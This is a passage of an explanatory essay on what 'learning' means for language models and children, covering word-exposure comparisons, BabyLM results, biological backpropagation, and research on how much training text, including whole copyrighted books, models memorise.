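Over 20 million training games, Othello-GPT developed an internal representation of the board that could guide its moves. Most people would say that it had learned the board. Whether they are right depends on the definition of "learn", which differs between computer science and psychology.

### Two definitions and some hard cases

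The usual technical definition of learning comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. A program learns from experience if the experience improves its performance at a task, according to a stated measure. For a language model in pretraining, the experience is the training text, the task is predicting the next token, and the measure is usually the loss on text outside the training data. The definition doesn't require a brain, understanding or a wish to improve.

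Psychology textbooks usually define learning as a fairly permanent change in behaviour, or in the capacity for it, that results from experience. Including capacity means that someone who learns the way to a shop but never goes there has still learned something. Requiring permanence rules out temporary changes such as tiredness. The change need not be an improvement, since a child can learn to fear dogs. *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) drops the permanence requirement and defines learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment.

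A program that fits a straight line to data learns by Tom Mitchell's definition because its performance improves with experience, though nobody would say it has a mind. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is a line, and each measurement has a random error with variance σ². With *n* measurements, the expected squared gap between the fitted line and the true one, averaged over the measured points, is 2σ²/*n*. Going from 10 measurements to 100 therefore cuts the expected squared gap by a factor of ten.

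Whether a lookup table learns depends on the task. Take a program that stores every product it sees from a 10-by-10 multiplication table and otherwise gives no answer. After *n* examples drawn at random, the expected share of the 100 questions it can answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 examples and 95% after 300. The program therefore learns the task of answering questions from that table, but not the task of multiplying numbers outside it, where its score stays at zero. Psychologists would also say it learns the table, because a child who memorises the table by rote has learned it.

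Evolution by natural selection also fits Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, if the learner is a population and the experience is many generations of births and deaths. Suppose 10% of a population carry a gene variant, and carriers leave 1.2 offspring for every one left by non-carriers. In the next generation the variant's share is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.90), or 11.8%. Bayes's rule for updating a belief gives the same number for a hypothesis that starts at 10%, if the new evidence is 1.2 times as likely under that hypothesis as under its rivals. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has analysed evolution as a restricted form of machine learning. Psychologists don't count evolution as learning, because it doesn't change an individual animal through that animal's own experience.

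The hardest case is in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from examples in its context while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the context pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then asks for the partner of 3. A program with a single weight *w*, which predicts *w* times the input, could start at *w* = 0 and take one step of gradient descent. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.2, the step gives

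*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The same answer comes from

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

but here no weight has changed. The formula just adds up the answers in the context, each multiplied by the product of its own input and the new input. A transformer can compute sums of this kind with attention, the part of the network that combines information from different tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), showed how, and found that small transformers trained on such problems behaved very much as if they were taking gradient steps.

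Ordinary language models don't always use the examples this way. Min and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification tasks barely fell. The models seem to have used the examples more to identify the task than to learn how to do it. But when Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently swapped the labels, so that "positive" meant "negative", larger models tended to follow the swap, which takes something closer to learning from the examples themselves.

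| Case | Tom Mitchell's definition | Textbook definition in psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | Yes | Yes, if a program can have behaviour |
| Lookup table | Yes for stored questions, no for new ones | Yes, as rote learning, with the same proviso |
| Natural selection | Yes, if the learner is the population | No |
| In-context learning | Yes, if the context counts as experience | Doubtful, since the effect ends with the conversation |
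| Training a network | Yes | Yes, if a program can have behaviour |

"The network learned to predict text" is literally true in the technical sense of "learn", and nearly so in the psychological sense. "The chatbot learned my name" is true within one conversation, but usually false if it means that the model's weights changed. Neither sense of "learn" implies that a network learns the way people do.

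### The complaint about borrowed words

Critics have objected to this sort of vocabulary for half a century. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked what he called wishful mnemonics. A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested renaming that part G0034 to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something.

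Lipton and Steinhardt renewed the complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They objected to "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meaning implies a claim that nobody has argued for. For example, a paper might define "curiosity" or "fear" by a formula and leave the reader to infer the everyday meaning.

Melanie Mitchell applied McDermott's phrase to "learning" in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, it should be able to use it in different contexts, and machines often couldn't. Her point has since lost some force, because Claude uses the same last-digit rule for sums and for journal citations. But it still partly holds, because the taxi networks trained on shortest routes gave good directions until researchers forced them to take detours. By August 2026 she was describing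 AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She now recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, who can't explain themselves either.

"Learn" does fairly well on McDermott's test. If engineers called training "procedure G0034", the network would still get better at handling new inputs, and anyone could measure the improvement. Understanding has no agreed measure, so renaming "understand" removes most of the evidence that a network does it.

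People usually defend borrowed words by saying that technical terms outgrow their origins. In physics, "work" is force times distance, so a man who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, even if his arm hurts. "Computer" was once a job title. Few people now think that a computer's memory holds recollections like a person's.

Avoiding the shared word can also hide a real similarity. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn which signals predict an event:

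ΔV = α(λ − V_total)

Here V is how strongly one signal predicts the event, V_total is the combined prediction of all the signals present, λ is what actually happens, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts a shock, so V for the light and λ are both 1. The experimenter now adds a tone to the light. The prediction is already right, so the error is zero and, under the rule, the rat will learn nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin had observed this effect, known as blocking, in the 1960s, although other laboratories have not always reproduced it.

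A network with one layer of weights, trained by gradient descent on the squared error, follows the same equation and shows blocking for the same reason. Reserving "learning" for rats and "parameter estimation" for networks would make that similarity easy to miss. But the equation covers only simple associations, so we can't use it to judge whether a language model resembles a child.

### How much language a child hears

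The First 1,000 Days project recorded family life in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. The recordings for one child, called Coral in *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), contained roughly 10 million words a year, or about 27,000 a day. This fits an estimate by Michael Frank, a Stanford cognitive scientist, who told Stanford Engineering that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words.

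Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb for English is three quarters of a word per token, which gives 11.25 trillion words. At 10 million words a year, that equals about 1.1 million years of Coral's childhood.

| Learner | Words | Years at 10 million words a year |
|---|---|---|
| Child at age two | 20 million | 2 |
| Largest standard BabyLM corpus | 100 million | 10 |
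| GPT-3 (Frank's figure) | 500 billion | 50,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.25 trillion | 1.1 million |

Published versions of this calculation vary a lot. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, estimates that young children hear at most a few thousand words a day. At 3,000 a day, a child would need about 10 million years to hear the Llama corpus. The results probably differ partly because people count different things. Raviv and colleagues included all the speech near the child, much of which was presumably adults talking to each other. On any of these estimates, a large model gets at least tens of thousands of times as much language as a toddler.

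Children take in far more data if raw sensory input is counted as well as words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that about 10¹⁴ bytes pass through a child's optic nerves in the first four years, roughly as much as the text that trains the largest models. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk, so vision can't fully explain how children learn language from so few words.

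According to several headlines in August 2026, babies still learn language better than AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, took the claim from a feature in *MIT Technology Review*. The feature was based on interviews with researchers, not a new experiment. In it, Frank said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2, a 2019 model, would be "a nonsense generator" if trained on 30 million words.

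### Models on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well models can learn from that much language. Since 2023, teams have competed to train the best model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The main tests of grammar use minimal pairs, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

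*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the winners from 2023 to 2025 and related work. Models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language generally scored below people. People also face a harder test, since they can judge a sentence without seeing its ungrammatical counterpart.

The winning models' training text often did not closely resemble the language children hear. Only about 19% of the 2024 winner's training text was transcribed speech, and about 10% was speech to children. In 2025, the winner of the 10-million-word track used no speech to children. Models also go through their text repeatedly. The rules now allow ten passes through 100 million words, which adds up to a billion words.

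Showing a model simple sentences first, as parents tend to do with children, has brought no consistent benefit. Choosing the order based on the model's own progress works better. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that such methods had a substantial effect. Both of that year's winning models were trained to fill in hidden tokens, with the easy ones hidden less often as training went on. It's hard to see what in a child's experience corresponds to this.

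Raviv and colleagues came closer to a child's situation. They trained a separate model for each of eight children on the speech recorded around that child, day by day and in order. One part of the model cuts the sound into units of 20 milliseconds and sorts them into 512 types. Another part learns to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds in at least 15 places. They compared the results with a standard checklist of 649 words, on which parents marked the words their child understood.

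The models' vocabularies grew at nearly the same pace as the children's. The children reached half of the checklist at ages between about 12 and 22 months, and the fitted curves for model and child differed by 22 days on average. Trained on 30% of Coral's daily speech, her model learned only 80 of the words, and on 10% it learned none. *Science* published the study in November.

The match in timing is less impressive than it looks, because Raviv and colleagues fitted three settings separately for each child (the learning rate, the amount of repetition, and how often the weights change), while each child's curve has only two parameters, a midpoint and a steepness. Even so, the models matched the midpoints well but the steepness only partly. The checklist is also imprecise. One parent reported that a child understood more than 150 words at eight months, which is extraordinarily early. For ages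 beyond 16 months, the researchers estimated the children's comprehension by extending the curves.

The model also needed the equivalent of 25 to 30 passes through each day's recorded speech, mostly repeats of recent days. For Coral, this comes to 250 to 300 million words a year. Raviv and colleagues compare the repetition to the replay of memories during sleep. The comparison may be fair, but nobody has shown that sleeping children replay a day's speech that many times.

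The speech was also cleaner than anything a child hears. Software transcribed the recordings, and a speech synthesiser read the transcripts back without the background noise. So although the model started with no knowledge of language, the software that prepared its data relied on a great deal of it. Real recordings are much harder to learn from. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes a model trained on audio from children's homes in English and French. Unlike a model trained on audiobooks, it didn't become better at telling apart the sounds of its own language. Building in some assumptions about speech recovered only part of that advantage.

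The experiment shows that a few years of household speech contain enough regularity for a general-purpose network to find words in it. This counts against the view that children need inborn knowledge of English sounds or words to get started. But the experiment covers sounds and vocabulary, and the long argument over inborn knowledge is mainly about grammar.

### Which words come first

Children's first words include "mommy", "daddy", "hi" and "bottle". Language models start with words such as "on", "you" and "his", according to work by Chang and Bergen (2022) that Fyshe (2025) describes in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*. Models learn words largely in order of frequency, and the most common words in text are the small grammatical ones. Frequency matters much less for children, who tend to learn concrete words early even if they hear "the" far more often than "bottle".

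Part of this difference comes from how researchers decide that a word has been learned. For children, they use parents' reports of what the child understands or says. For a model, Chang and Bergen used surprisal, which is the loss on a single word, measured in bits. They counted the word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level it reached in training.

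Suppose the vocabulary has 32,768 words, so that random guessing gives a surprisal of 15 bits. If "on" eventually reaches 5 bits, the halfway point is 10 bits, a probability of 1 in 1,024. But "on" makes up about 1 in 150 words of English. A model that ignored context and gave "on" a probability of 1/150 everywhere would have a surprisal of 7.2 bits, well below the halfway point. It would count as having learned the word even though it couldn't predict where the word belongs. "Bottle" is far too rare for a model to reach the halfway point this way. Chang and Bergen found that models go through a stage of predicting from single-word frequencies, as the Pythia models do early in their training.

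The orders look more alike when the comparison is narrower. Raviv and colleagues compared each child with a model trained on language from the same household, and they looked only at nouns, which leaves out grammatical words. They found strong agreement between child and model on the order in which the nouns were learned, at least where there was enough training data. The 2026 BabyLM Challenge now scores models on this kind of similarity. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), its organisers track each word's surprisal during training and compare the curves with data on children's vocabulary.

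### What each learner gets to learn from

In pretraining, a language model gets one kind of signal, the difference between the probabilities it gave and the token that came next. A child who says "juice" may get juice, a question, or a cup of milk, which the child can object to. Popescu-Belis counts this constant interaction as a basic difference between children and language models, along with models' lack of bodies. Chatbots do get rewards in later training, but these depend on whether people or programs judge an answer to be good, not on whether the answer got the model something it wanted.

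Infants' learning can depend heavily on interaction. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) exposed nine-month-old American infants to Mandarin in 12 play sessions with live speakers. Afterwards, these infants could distinguish Mandarin sounds that English doesn't use. Other infants who got the same material on video or audio recordings showed no measurable learning.

The First 1,000 Days models, by contrast, learned from sound alone. Their success shows that the sound contains the information, but without a person in front of them, infants may be unable to extract it or may not try. A model's success on a child's data therefore doesn't show how the child learns.

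Adding sight lets a model link words to things, which it can't do from sound alone. Scientific American reported on a model that Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The network turns each video frame and each utterance into a vector. Training raises the dot product of a frame and an utterance from the same moment, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the vectors for the word and for frames showing a ball end up close together. Given a word and four pictures, the model picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test used only 22 categories, and most of the model's failures were on things a two-year-old would find easy.

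Conversation is harder to add. A 2025 paper is titled *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, and its subtitle adds that reinforcement learning inspired by child development isn't enough either. That could mean that something else is missing, or only that a few million lines of transcript are a poor substitute for talking to get something, as a child does when she wants juice.

### Does the brain use backpropagation?

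Backpropagation computes how much each unit in a network contributed to the error. For a unit *j* in the middle of the network, the error signal is

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σ wₖⱼδₖ

where δₖ is the error signal of a unit *k* in the next layer, wₖⱼ is the weight from *j* to *k*, and f′(zⱼ) is the slope of the unit's own response. Suppose the slope is 1 and the unit feeds two others, with weights 0.5 and −2, whose errors are 0.4 and 0.1. Its error signal is 0.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0, so its incoming weights don't change.

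The sum uses the same weights in reverse. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, mostly carry signals one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections leading back, with matching strengths. If the return weights in the example were both 1, the error signal would be 0.5 and the unit would change when it shouldn't. Neuroscientists know of no mechanism that keeps the two sets matched. The biologist Francis Crick raised objections of this kind in 1989.

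The return connections needn't match the forward ones exactly. Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) sent the errors back through fixed random connections, and their networks still learned because the forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. This method worked on small problems, but Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that it did far worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs. Later versions with adjustable return connections narrowed the gap.

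The best-known error signal in the brain involves dopamine. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Temporal-difference learning, a machine learning algorithm, describes their activity well. But the dopamine signal is largely the same for the many cells that receive it, whereas backpropagation computes a separate signal for each unit.

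Some evidence points to more specific messages. Valerio Francioni and colleagues (first posted in 2023) gave mice a task in which activity in some selected brain cells counted towards a reward and activity in others counted against it. Signals in a cell's outer branches differed depending on its group, as they should if each cell receives its own error message. This is far from showing that the messages equal a gradient. Song and colleagues (2024) argue for a different scheme, in which the brain first settles on the activity it should have had and then adjusts its connections to fit. The brain may well solve the same problem as backpropagation, which is deciding which connections to change, but nobody has shown that it uses the same method.

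Similar activity in language models and brains is not enough to show that they learn by the same mechanism. Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues recorded from the brains of children and adults and found that word-level responses appear in some regions only in older people. Language models follow a similar course, acquiring representations during training that match only the adult brain. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in a review in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, interpret this sort of match as a sign that models capture something relevant to human language processing. They argue that a claim that the mechanism is the same would need further evidence from behaviour, timing, biology and interventions. Two learners can develop similar representations in different ways because they learn from the same language.

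### Should evolution count as pretraining?

One objection to comparing word counts is that a language model starts from random weights, while a newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, the fair comparison is between pretraining and evolution plus childhood. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called pretraining a crappy version of evolution. Josh Tenenbaum similarly says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that AI can start "very dumb" and become very smart, whereas people are "intelligent from the start".

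Humans and other animals are born with some abilities and preferences. A foal can stand within an hour or two of birth, too soon to have learned it by trial and error. Human babies can do less at birth, but they prefer speech to many other sounds and look longer at faces. A network with random weights starts with no such abilities or preferences and has to get everything from its data.

It also suggests a fairer test, which is how quickly a model learns something new after pretraining. The gap is much smaller on this test. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3, given the definition of a made-up word, could usually use the word in a sensible sentence. Small children can similarly pick up part of a new word's meaning after hearing it used once or twice.

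But the analogy has trouble explaining where a child's knowledge comes from, because the genome is so small. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 16,000 for every bit in the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Evolution can't have passed on a table of trained weights, so it must have passed on something more compact, such as a wiring plan and rules for learning. In AI, the counterpart would be the engineers' choice of architecture and update rule.

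Pretraining also differs from evolution in its feedback, since an animal's life affects natural selection almost only through its number of surviving descendants, while every token in a corpus has its own loss. The text in that corpus comes from people already shaped by evolution, childhood and usually school, so pretraining gives a model the products of all three at once. These include the multiplication table and the plot of *Hamlet*, which people don't inherit through evolution.

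For this reason the objection is much stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Evolution may have given children a head start on grammar, as Noam Chomsky has long argued. Bazin and colleagues point out that language models seem to have no built-in bias towards human grammars, so a model that reached human level after training on only as many words as a child hears would be evidence that no such bias is necessary. No model has clearly done so yet. But children don't inherit vocabulary, since a baby born in Beijing and adopted in Boston grows up speaking English. They have to learn it from the 10 million or so words a year that they hear, so the original word count is a fair comparison for vocabulary.

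## Memorise, copy, compress: how much of the training text stays in the weights

OpenAI says publicly that its models keep no copies of their training text, while authors who have sued AI companies describe the models as giant copying machines. Researchers can test both claims by measuring how much a model has memorised, but the two main measures can give conflicting results for the same text.

### Extraction

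Researchers usually test for memorisation by trying to make the model reproduce a training text. They take 100 tokens from the text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A model that picks tokens at random, in line with their probabilities, may fail on one attempt and succeed on another. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated the chance of success directly, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the 50 correct tokens.

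If the model gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, its chance of getting all 50 right is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if that chance is at least 0.1%, which takes an average probability of about 0.87 per token. This threshold is far above what good guessing achieves. They tested Llama 3.1 on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training, and apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a chance as high as one in 10¹⁵.

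But a model can output a text it never stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that can multiply would produce these 31 digits even if they had never appeared in its data. Extraction can also miss memorised text, because a model may hold a lot of information about a passage and still get one of the 50 tokens wrong.

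### Prediction as compression

Morris and colleagues avoid both errors by measuring memorisation in bits. Their method relies on a result from the 1940s: anything that predicts text well can also compress it well.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how the conversion works. Suppose a model always gives "cat" a probability of 0.75 and "dog" 0.25, and the message is "cat cat dog". The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower three quarters to "cat" and the upper quarter to "dog". It keeps the part that belongs to the actual word, then divides that part in the same proportions for the next word.

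| Word | Range that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| cat | 0 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| dog | 0.4219 to 0.5625 | 0.1406 |

Any number in the last range identifies the message. The binary fraction 0.0111, or 0.4375 in decimal, lies inside it, so the four digits 0111 are enough to encode the message. Someone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the three words.

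The width of the last range is the product of the probabilities, and the ideal code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of that width, here 2.83 bits. This method, called arithmetic coding, uses at most two bits more than the ideal, which hardly matters for a long text. The ideal length is also the model's total loss on the message, measured in bits, so training that lowers the loss makes the model a better compressor. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) cites several text compressors that work this way.

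A language model can also compress data that was not in its training text. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla predicted each part from the parts just before it, and can hardly have stored the recordings.

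The compressed file is also separate from the model. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but decompressing the file requires the model, whose weights take up about 14 gigabytes. With the weights included, the compressed version is about 14 times the size of the original. The equivalence of prediction and compression therefore doesn't show that a model's weights contain a text that the model can compress.

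### Memorisation in bits

To find out what the weights contain about a particular text, Morris and colleagues compare two models. One is the trained model they are studying, and the other is a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of that kind of text. If the two models give the text the probabilities p_model and p_ref, then

memorised bits = log₂(p_model / p_ref)

or zero if the reference model does better. The result is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what general knowledge would save. The probabilities below are invented to show how this differs from extraction.

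| Text | p_ref | p_model | Extracted? | Memorised bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.5 | 0.99 | Yes | 1 |
| A random 31-digit serial number | 10⁻³¹ | 0.99 | Yes | 103 |
| 50 tokens of prose, at 0.3 and 0.7 per token | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | No | 61 |

Morris and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement in real models. They trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. As they enlarged the training set, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it nearly matched the share for unseen passages, so the remaining successes came from general patterns the models had learned from text. In other cases they could extract nothing, but could still tell quite reliably from the loss on a passage whether it had been in the training set.

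The accuracy of the bit count depends on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger collection that included the same passages. The method would count anything that model had memorised as general knowledge, and so understate memorisation.

### How much the weights can hold

Random text removes this difficulty because general knowledge doesn't help predict it. Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. If a model assigns a string a higher probability than chance, it must have stored something about that string.

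As the researchers added strings, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight, enough for about 35,600 complete strings. Most of the models held between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the strings.

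At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which by their figure take up around 7 terabytes. The weights could hold about 0.05% of that text uncompressed. The true share is probably smaller, because at about four characters per token the text would take up 60 terabytes. Even if the model could compress all 7 terabytes as well as Llama 2 compresses Wikipedia, the result would take up about 620 gigabytes, far more than the weights can hold. The weights also have to store grammar, facts and whatever the model uses for arithmetic.

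The number of bits stored per weight depends on the task and the training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier measurements of about 2 bits when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In their work on grokking, Song and Ye measured 0.78 bits in models that had to store random answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, and cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. At any of these rates, a model can't store most of its training text word for word.

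But it can easily store some texts whole. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. At about one bit per character, a common estimate for English, the novel compresses to 34 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights has room for about 930,000 novels of that length. This extrapolates a long way from Morris and colleagues' small models, but even a thousandth of that capacity would hold about 930 such novels.

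### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues looked for such books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They picked half at random. The others included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta, which makes the Llama models. For each book, they tested passages starting about every ten characters and measured how much of the text lay inside at least one extracted passage.

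Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, but even then only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 could be extracted. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each column uses a different minimum chance of extracting a passage.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
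|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter* and all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Longer prompts would raise these shares. When the researchers supplied 800 tokens instead of 50, the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

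Extracting a book in 50-token pieces requires already having much of the book. Cooper and colleagues also showed that Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", if someone supplies the next chapter heading whenever the model stops. The result scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original.

Passages like these also count as memorised when measured in bits. A 50-token passage that Llama produces half the time takes one bit to encode using the model's predictions. Ordinary passages from the novel it was not trained on take about 50 bits or more. Unless *Harry Potter* is vastly easier to guess than other novels, the weights store the information that accounts for the difference.

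Repetition is part of the reason some books are stored and others aren't. Microsoft did not train its model Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, so Cooper and colleagues used it as a check. They could extract from it only four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Popular books also appear online in many quotations and copies. But training matters too, since each new generation of Llama generally memorised more of particular books than earlier models of similar size.

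Commercial models store books as well. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long passages of some books from all four models they tested. The amounts varied widely, and most of their attempts yielded little.

### How the weights store a text

A model can recite a passage without storing it as one continuous record. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took partly trained Pythia models and trained two copies of each further on the same data, but gave one copy additional new passages from the internet, repeated at set intervals. Any difference between the copies must come from those passages.

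The other model, which had not seen the passage, also correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the exposed model recited. General knowledge of English is enough to predict many words and punctuation marks.

Huang and colleagues then tested how the opening words of a passage trigger the rest. They replaced the activations for the opening words with those from unrelated text. If the opening words retrieved a stored record, this should have disrupted every token that followed. Some tokens changed, but others depended on their grammatical surroundings, as a closing bracket depended on the opening one. Where the opening words mattered, their influence came mostly through the middle layers, which encode features more abstract than the exact words.

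This also explains why it is hard to make a model forget a passage. Huang and colleagues tested methods meant to remove memorised passages from a small model. After two of these methods, the original prompts still produced 22% of the passages in full, and prompts with a synonym swapped in or a slightly different starting point produced 56%. Huang and colleagues call "verbatim memorization" something of a misnomer, because the model rebuilds the verbatim output from pieces, some of which it also uses for ordinary text.

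Models reproduce different kinds of text for different reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models could reproduce into three groups. Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses, and accounts for most of what the models reproduce. Reconstruction covers predictable sequences such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model could continue without ever having seen them, so they contain few memorised bits, like the answer to 2¹⁰⁰. Recollection covers everything else, and made up 4.49% of the reproduced passages in the smallest model and 11.34% in the largest.

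Huang and colleagues found little sign that large models memorise a text after seeing it once. After one exposure, a model with 6.9 billion weights could continue a passage correctly for only about 12 tokens, even though the batches were smaller than in real pretraining, which strengthens the effect of each example. They also inspected rare passages that Pythia seemed to have memorised and found mostly filled-in templates, variants of common texts and continuing patterns. The recollection group probably contains many similar cases, since it includes texts that appear up to five times in the data, and much of its ordinary prose is legal or religious text that resembles other passages there.

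Memorised passages can still be partly separated from a model's other abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in different directions. Reciting one passage may depend heavily on one direction, but other passages depend on different ones. Averaged over many texts, the loss is therefore almost flat along these directions and steep along those that most texts use. Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and measured what it could still do.

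| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, and after it, 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the share fell to 16.1%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones, with a 78% drop on the names of company heads.

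This result counts against the idea that recitation and reasoning use exactly the same weights. It is less clear why arithmetic suffered. The model may have memorised sums, or it may use exact rules that only arithmetic needs, like the last-digit rule in Claude. Merullo and colleagues accept that flat directions could contain precise mechanisms of this kind. They also don't claim to have erased the passages, which might reappear after further training. The edit also raised the loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 per token.

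### Blurry pictures and copies

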